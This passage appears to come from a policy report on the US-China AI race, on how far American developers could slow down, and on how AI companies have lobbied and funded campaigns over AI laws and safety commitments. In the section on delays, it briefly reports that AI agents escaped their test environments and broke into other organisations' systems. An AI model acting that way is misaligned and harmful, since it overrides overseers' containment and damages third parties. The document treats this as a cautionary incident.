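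### Weeks or years

A disclosure law like California's causes hardly any delay. The delay from testing before release is harder to judge, but even giving the federal government the full thirty days of voluntary early access would use up only about a seventh of the average American lead over China.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules need not slow an industry down, and cites examples from finance and medicine. In Britain, financial firms that tested new products under the regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner than firms using the standard procedure. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

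The drug example is less reassuring for AI than Abiri intends. A review of 9.9 months is a great improvement for a drug company, but it is longer than the average lead in AI. Some of the other evidence is only loosely related to AI. A survey in which investors asked for regulatory clarity, for instance, was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Complying with a testing rule for AI could take weeks if the regulator had expert staff and a deadline, and much longer if it had neither.

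Developers also lose time without regulation. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More careful development might have taken no longer overall if it had avoided these setbacks, but no one knows which precautions would have worked.

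When the companies explain what keeps America ahead, they emphasize other factors more than light regulation. Chhabra named chips. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) tied the lead to "chips, data, talent and energy". The economics blog Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by driving Chinese AI researchers out of the country. If these factors can each change the lead by a year, a month's delay for testing matters less than any of them.

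### What China has regulated

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, praised Trump for cancelling Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said the order had hamstrung American companies with no thought for whether China would do the same. "Obviously not", he added. But China's binding rules for generative AI had been in force since 2023.

Those rules require companies to undergo security assessments, file their algorithms with the government and respect "core socialist values". Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, but the process then became faster. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and most leading models later passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

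China's rules are weak evidence that it is already slowing down for safety. The government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft, and Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The rules cover services offered to the public, so a developer can train a more capable model without waiting for approval. Many of them concern political content, which has little to do with losing control of an AI system. Still, the rules show that the Chinese government will delay a product when it cares enough about the reason. Chinese developers also stayed close to the frontier despite a stricter release procedure than any in the United States at the time.

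When American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Beijing described the appeals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. This reaction is poor evidence that China would refuse any limit. Amodei's essay, which set off the exchange, had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and Guo was objecting to that sort of language.

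The American government was no keener on a slowdown. Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Each government can therefore say that the other won't slow down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. According to the blog Noahpinion, cooperation is more likely if the United States is comfortably ahead. Both could be right if a secure American lead made China willing to negotiate, but only over terms that let it catch up. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the two governments' existing AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance.

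### The case against race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can spread insecurity and shut down discussion even if nobody is racing. A real race would encourage developers to cut corners and could lead to conflict. The winner of a race might hold a dangerous amount of power.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He calls it a fiction that the United States and China are racing for a decisive and lasting advantage, but fears that believing in the race could start one. If American officials remove safety rules because they think China is racing, Chinese officials have a reason to race too, and people who want safeguards lose the argument in both countries. A participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of the American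 plan had made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. Fear of losing the race could also lead to conflict. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought an American company was close to AGI.

Abiri disputes the final step of the argument, that the race is a reason to delay regulation. In the near term, weaker rules leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, they make it easier for small groups to use AI to build biological weapons. In the long term, developers racing for AGI may deploy systems that nobody can control. An American developer's mistake would hurt Americans first, whoever was ahead. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, takes the opposite view, and is quoted in Lawfare, a national security publication, as saying that "the risks of not moving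 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A government that waits to regulate until its lead is safe may never regulate, because its rivals are a few months behind. Meanwhile, the developers become harder to restrain, because the race makes them what the AI Now Institute calls "too strategically important" to fail.

These critics' case against postponing safety rules is much more convincing than their case about the rivalry itself. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play. But if both countries are in a prisoner's dilemma like the two companies', neither can escape it by stopping alone. Abiri's evidence that leads vanish in months can also be used against that conclusion, since a country with a small lead has little time for caution.

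### Slowing by no more than the lead

Amodei accepts that the danger calls for a slower pace. But as Bauschard reports his argument, developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slow down more than that, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance.

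This makes the lead a budget of time. Suppose the Chinese developers continue at full speed and the Americans, who had been moving equally fast, slow to a fraction *s* of that speed. The gap then closes by 1 − *s* months each month, so a lead of *L* months lasts for *L*/(1 − *s*) months. Using Epoch AI's average lag and the two ends of its range:

| American lead | Lasts, at a complete stop | Lasts, at half speed | Lasts, at three-quarters speed |
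|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |

The delay is the same in every column. After 14 months at half speed, American developers have made seven months of progress, so they are seven months behind where they would have been. A cautious government would plan on four months and keep some in reserve, because it can't be sure how large its lead is.

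Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. A seven-month lead would cover only part of that time, and the rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down too. That is why his plan also includes tighter export controls and an attempt at global coordination. Douglas objects that smugglers will get the chips anyway and that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump.

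American developers may be able to delay for longer than the table shows, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying, but if half did, Chinese developers would slow down whenever the Americans did, and a seven-month lead would allow 14 months of delay. The same lead would allow a one-year delay if about 40% of Chinese progress came from copying, and a two-year delay if about 70% did.

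Parrack is even more optimistic. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. The American developer could then slow to about half its full speed and keep its lead indefinitely. But Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind since 2023 with far less computing power, so following is evidently easier than leading. A follower that caught up would lose that advantage, and might find pulling ahead much harder than catching up.

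Most of the rules in dispute would use up little of this lead. If every new model waits a month for testing while research continues, each release comes a month later, but the delay doesn't accumulate. It does accumulate if the developer can't start its next model until testing ends. If each model takes three months of work and one month of waiting, the developer moves at three-quarters speed and loses a seven-month lead in 28 months.

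The lead over China also belongs to the whole country, and no single company has as large a lead over its rivals. If Anthropic or OpenAI waited a month alone, it would fall behind the other. If a law made both wait, the country would still be six months ahead of China. So the rival that keeps a leading developer from waiting is usually American, and American law can bind it. Amodei (2026) set out principles for an AI law in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and doesn't treat the lead as a reason to put off legislation.

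## What the companies have done about proposed laws

A company risks little by calling for regulation in general. Its letters to legislators, the amendments it requests and the candidates its executives fund are better evidence of what it wants, because they concern particular rules. Since 2023 the same companies have taken different sides on a European law, several state laws and two rival federal bills.

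### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new government agency should license the most capable AI models. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some European lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against classing general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and gave them separate duties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with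 the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a licence would have applied to every leading developer's future models, while the high-risk label would have made a product that OpenAI already sold more expensive. OpenAI also had a practical reason to object to the label. The Act's original design attached duties to how a model was used, and a developer can't know whether a customer will use its model to write poems or to reject job applicants.

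The final Act still regulates OpenAI. It requires developers to test and secure any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to report serious incidents. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and lawmakers use the total as a rough guide to how capable a model will be.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California testing bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

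OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill.

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's letter recommending "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, companies would choose their own precautions and pay if they caused a catastrophe. Legislators then dropped a planned state regulator from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

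Enforcement before any harm occurred was the part of the bill most likely to delay a release, so a racing company can be expected to want it removed. But a leading company can also be expected to oppose liability unless the law caps it, and Anthropic proposed relying on liability. One possible explanation is that a company can give little weight to a lawsuit that would come only after a catastrophe, especially if the damage would be more than the company could pay for.

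Many of the bill's opponents were outside the AI industry, including eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and so could miss small models used in dangerous settings and burden large models used in harmless settings.

Kwon's preference for federal law is also common, but OpenAI's later conduct makes it a less convincing explanation. Seven months after Kwon's letter, the company asked the White House to override state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation. If OpenAI had objected only to which government was regulating it, it should have asked for a binding federal rule.

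### Trying to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the provision. They argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules.

Anthropic opposed the freeze. In a New York Times guest essay that June, Dario Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead (reported in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze.

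The companies' support for the freeze fits the incentive argument better than anything else in the record. A single national standard would have addressed the companies' complaint about conflicting rules, but the House bill set no such standard and would have left developers with almost no AI-specific rules for a decade.

In December 2025, President Trump tried an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's new AI law still took effect three weeks later.

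Some Republicans also oppose overriding the states. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal pre-emption a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Three state laws that passed

SB 53, California's disclosure law, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety test results and their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

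Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, noting that it would legally require practices that many frontier developers already followed, and that it exempted smaller companies. OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed the bill. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Industry associations opposed the bill.

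Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. Anthropic already published such plans, so its endorsement is only modest evidence that it would make sacrifices for safety. The endorsement does fit the idea that a company will accept a rule that also binds its rivals, since SB 53 stops them from saving money by publishing less.

New York's RAISE Act started out much stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing on changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the law close to SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for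 Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was also removed during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".

In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that RAISE's key definitions were too broad for companies to know how to comply, and that the state might penalise a developer before it had a chance to fix a fault. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the amended law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, without mentioning the earlier objections.

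Vague definitions are a good reason to ask for clearer ones, but they don't explain why the ban on unreasonably risky releases was removed, since legislators could have defined the risk more precisely. We would expect its removal if the incentive argument is right, because the ban was the clause that could have kept a finished model off the market.

Illinois went further than California or New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires annual audits by an independent third party. Ninia Linero, a representative of the technology executives' coalition TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Capitol News Illinois reported. The objection is reasonable, because few organisations have audited an AI developer's management of catastrophic risk.

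OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. The Daily Herald reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect companies' secrets. Another amendment made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. The audits begin in January 2028, according to the same report.

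An SB 315 audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan can pass. The audit also doesn't have to happen before release. Even so, the two companies accepted outside audits when much of their industry was lobbying against the requirement, and someone relying on the incentive argument would not have predicted that with much confidence.

OpenAI may have worried more about lawsuits than audits. The blog post *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* reports that OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Supporting audits while seeking protection from liability is consistent with a leading company's incentives.

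The similarity of the three state laws also weakens the complaint about conflicting rules. The laws differ in some ways, such as how quickly a developer must report an incident, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share a core template. A developer that complies with one has already done much of what the others require.

### Federal lobbying

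OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. This was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The third-quarter total is small by the industry's standards, equal to about an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

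The spending total doesn't show what the companies asked for. It combines Anthropic's spending to promote mandatory testing with any spending by other companies to prevent it, and some of Nvidia's spending may concern its dispute with the government over chip exports. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, so spending would probably have risen even if the companies had only wanted to keep track of them.

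### Who paid for the election campaigns

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC focused on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, investor Ron Conway and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Lehane helped found it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and similar groups want a single national framework in place of state laws.

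The rival network, Public First, favours tighter regulation. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Reuters put one of those gifts at $20 million.

| Donor | Type | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
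| Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway | Investors | Leading the Future | More than $100 million, together with Brockman |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Executive | Leading the Future | Share of the same total; withdrew a further $25 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Nonprofit linked to Public First | At least $20 million, barred from election use |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Executive | Public First | $1 million |

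OpenAI itself is not among Leading the Future's named founding donors, so the group's aims are better evidence of what OpenAI's investors and president want than of company policy. But the distinction is small, because OpenAI's president funds the group and the company's head of global affairs helped set it up. Meta, by contrast, used company money. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

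Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. That total includes personal donations as well as company ones, and it counts money from Anthropic, so it greatly overstates how much went towards fighting regulation.

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. The group spent $8.2 million against him. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the two networks for and against Bores, which implies that the network supporting him spent about $13 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

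The campaign then began to lose its donors' support. Brockman withdrew the $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and Conway's aide said that Conway regretted giving. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. By mid-October it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Together these amounts were about half the original sum, so some of that sum had probably been pledges that donors never paid. The politicians Leading the Future later supported included Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

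*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that groups and individuals who favour regulation had meanwhile spent $48 million. Technology workers back one of these groups, the Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Some of the money in favour of regulation came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, had told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was no longer true by October.

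### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

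Figures that combine AI with cryptocurrency look even worse for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, later found that they had won every safe race they entered, which lets them advertise a high success rate.

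Most of the money in those twelve races probably came from crypto. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. The results show that AI money didn't win many close seats, but they are weak evidence about whether it could have. Voters also had many reasons unrelated to AI to reject Republicans.

Legislators may respond to the threat of spending even if the spending rarely works. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donated to candidates who take AI risks seriously, told Curi he wanted to keep politicians from staying silent for fear of a rich opponent. If that fear has faded since the midterms, the companies' direct lobbying on the text of bills will matter more than their executives' donations.

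### Anthropic's call for binding tests

Anthropic's position is the hardest to explain by incentives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws had been right while the dangers were unclear, because early rules might have missed the real risks. He now wanted AI regulated like aircraft. An outside evaluator would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

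The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government "authorized and inspected". Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Taken at face value, his proposal is the sort of rule that can cost a leading developer billions of dollars in delayed sales.

The timing of Anthropic's proposal also suited the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court, while Congress discussed pre-empting state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation. By publishing a proposal, the company could influence a law that Congress might pass anyway.

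Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its advocacy invites political backlash, and Curi reports that Trump's allies opened a new line of attack on the company in September. Prospectuses routinely list risks, so the warning alone is weak evidence that the advocacy has hurt the company. But the backlash falls on Anthropic, while any safer rules would also benefit its rivals, so a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to advocate less.

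### Two federal bills

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the bill's forerunner in June had borrowed the idea of independent audits from Illinois and expanded it. A ten-year freeze on state laws would therefore have removed the model for the main federal bill.

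The comparison below is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act. For Anthropic's draft, the sources are Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
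| Size tests for heavier duties | Two tiers; the top one needs revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue of $500 million |
| Outside checks | Annual audit for large developers, plus ongoing assessment for the very largest | Evaluation every 180 days |
| Who may evaluate | For the very largest developers, organisations that Commerce has licensed | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
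| Standard of safety | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce can't set one |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Length of a stop | 45 days at first, then 90, renewable | 45 days at first |
| Harm that justifies a stop | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same amounts, also imminent |
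| State rules overridden | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | The same, plus state power to suspend a model over such risk |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a stop order | Amounts in brackets or blank |
| Later changes | Commerce updates the requirements | Congress has to pass a new law |

The most important difference is in the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model and justify the order at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must first persuade a judge, who owes no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge must also consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in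 use.

Anthropic has a lot of money at stake in this clause. The company takes in about $8 billion in 45 days at its third-quarter rate, so suspending a model that earned half its revenue would cost it about $4 billion.

Anthropic also has reason to distrust officials after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the shutdown order in June. Someone who cared only about safety might still want a judge to check a hostile administration's power over an AI developer. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the clause as a guard against abuse and compared it to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace hazards rarely threaten permanent disaster, and that even in workplace cases a court can issue an order before the company is notified.

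Fear of officials explains the evaluator clause less well. Both bills let a developer choose its own evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please its client. The FRONTIER Act limits this by requiring evaluators of the largest developers to prove their independence to get a licence, which they can lose if a model they approved turns out to be unsafe. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators certify themselves and the Commerce Department can't set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

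A hostile administration could also abuse a licensing power by licensing only its friends. But Amodei had accepted that risk in June, when he proposed evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect. On this clause, Anthropic privately asked Congress for less than it had publicly requested four months earlier.

The critics are less persuasive on some other clauses. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft prevents any other federal agency from suspending a model. But the FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The two bills also have the same damage thresholds, and Cimino says Anthropic took its thresholds from California law.

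Anthropic's draft is stricter in places. Its computing threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing about the draft, credits it with better rules on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a small developer that finds a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model may escape the law until Congress acts.

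Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to override state laws too. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty states' rules. In return, a federal regulator could tighten the Act's requirements as AI improves, while Anthropic's draft would override state laws and leave any tightening to Congress.

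Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's public framework into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause, which he called "not precise enough", so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because the first text a company circulates tends to become the starting point for a compromise.

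### How well incentives explain the record

A company that cares about its position in the race is likely to oppose rules that could delay a release or expose it to unlimited damages, and to accept rules that are easy to follow and bind its rivals equally. OpenAI's record fits this prediction well, and Anthropic's fits it about half the time.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Fit with the incentive argument |
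|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk label for general models | Lobbied against it | No comparable campaign on record | Good, though OpenAI had an ordinary objection |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought weaker enforcement, then cautiously favourable | Good for OpenAI, partial for Anthropic |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws | Had asked for pre-emption | Opposed the freeze | Good for OpenAI, poor for Anthropic |
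| SB 53 | Sought alternative ways to comply | Endorsed | Good, because the law is cheap and common |
| RAISE Act | Supported the amended law | Criticised the strict version, supported the amended one | Good |
| SB 315 | Supported | Supported | Partial, because audits are intrusive but don't delay release |
| Federal testing law | No comparable draft on record | Asked for blocking power, then drafted a weak form of it | Mixed |

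Amodei's opposition to the freeze on state laws is the clearest evidence against the view that Anthropic acts only out of financial interest. The freeze would have saved the company money, and he could have said nothing and let others defeat it. He may have wanted to keep state laws as leverage for a federal one, but that would still mean Anthropic prefers a binding federal law to none.

Anthropic's draft bill is the clearest reason not to take its public position at face value. The company was not responding to anyone else's text, so it could propose what it wanted, yet it chose unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for stopping a model. It may have thought a stronger bill could not pass, but Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced one with sponsors from both parties.

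OpenAI's support for SB 315 could mean that the company has changed its mind since opposing SB 1047 in 2024, or that the two bills had different requirements. Both required outside audits, but SB 1047 would also have forbidden the release of unreasonably risky models. The FRONTIER Act is a better test because it combines audits with the power to suspend a model. A company that supports the audits but lobbies against the suspension power will have shown fairly clearly which kind of regulation it prefers.

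## How competition shapes the wording and keeping of safety commitments

American laws on frontier AI mostly let developers decide whether to release a model. Companies therefore largely write their own rules on when to hold a model back, and they can rewrite those rules when a rival gets ahead.

### What makes a promise credible

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by 1 June and to pay the owner $500 for every day after that. The promise has a clear trigger (the date), the owner can check whether the kitchen is finished, breaking the promise costs the builder money, and the contract makes no exception for a better-paid job. An AI developer's safety commitments can be judged on the same four points.

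In a race, a company's promise to delay a release is believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what the company would lose by waiting. In the two-company example, a company earns $2 billion less by waiting three months than by releasing on time, whatever its rival does, so the penalty would have to be more than $2 billion. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but the maximum fine is $1 million, a two-thousandth of that amount. Damage to the company's reputation could cost it more than the fine, if customers and employees notice the broken promise.

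Companies also set out their legal obligations separately from their voluntary commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document covering its legal duties in California and Europe, while its main safety framework still includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separating them may let a company promise more in the voluntary document without risking a fine for breaking those promises, though a court might not accept the distinction.

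### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a value-aligned rival that is close to building AGI. The trigger for this promise includes a number that nobody can measure, and OpenAI would decide which rivals were value-aligned. The charter names no outside judge and sets no penalty. It has no exit clause either, but it leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which would give OpenAI nearly as easy a way out. The promise would also be hardest to keep when it came due, because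 OpenAI would have to stop competing just as a rival was about to succeed.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, still cited the charter's clause about stepping aside as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In April, Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* and didn't include the clause. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the company's position is less clear because the charter was still on its website in June. However, Altman promised in *Our principles* to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, and he didn't mention the clause's absence.

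One reason to drop the promise is that keeping it could concentrate power. Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that nobody should have the ring, Euronews reports. If one leading developer lent its staff and computers to another, a single project would hold most of the world's AI capability. But this risk was just as real in 2018, when OpenAI had much less to give up.

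### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safety commitment because of what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for catastrophic dangers and responds to them.

The first version, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", rated models from low to critical. OpenAI gave this rating after adding safeguards, so a highly capable model could still qualify as medium. The new version drops the two lower levels and asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with High or Critical capability. Fortune (2025) therefore slightly overstates the change when it contrasts OpenAI's earlier promise not to release anything above medium risk with the new version, under which the company might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had done so.

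The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then require less of itself in that area, on three conditions:

- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

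The public would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause, which the charter did not promise. However, an internal group makes the recommendation and the company's leadership decides, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the conditions hold.

The first condition is hard to verify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's model refuses 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's refuses 80%, including all those the rival's refuses. A criminal who tries both models succeeds 60% of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its model refuses only 50%, still including the rival's 40%, the criminal's success rate stays at 60%, because the rival's model already answers every request that OpenAI's does.

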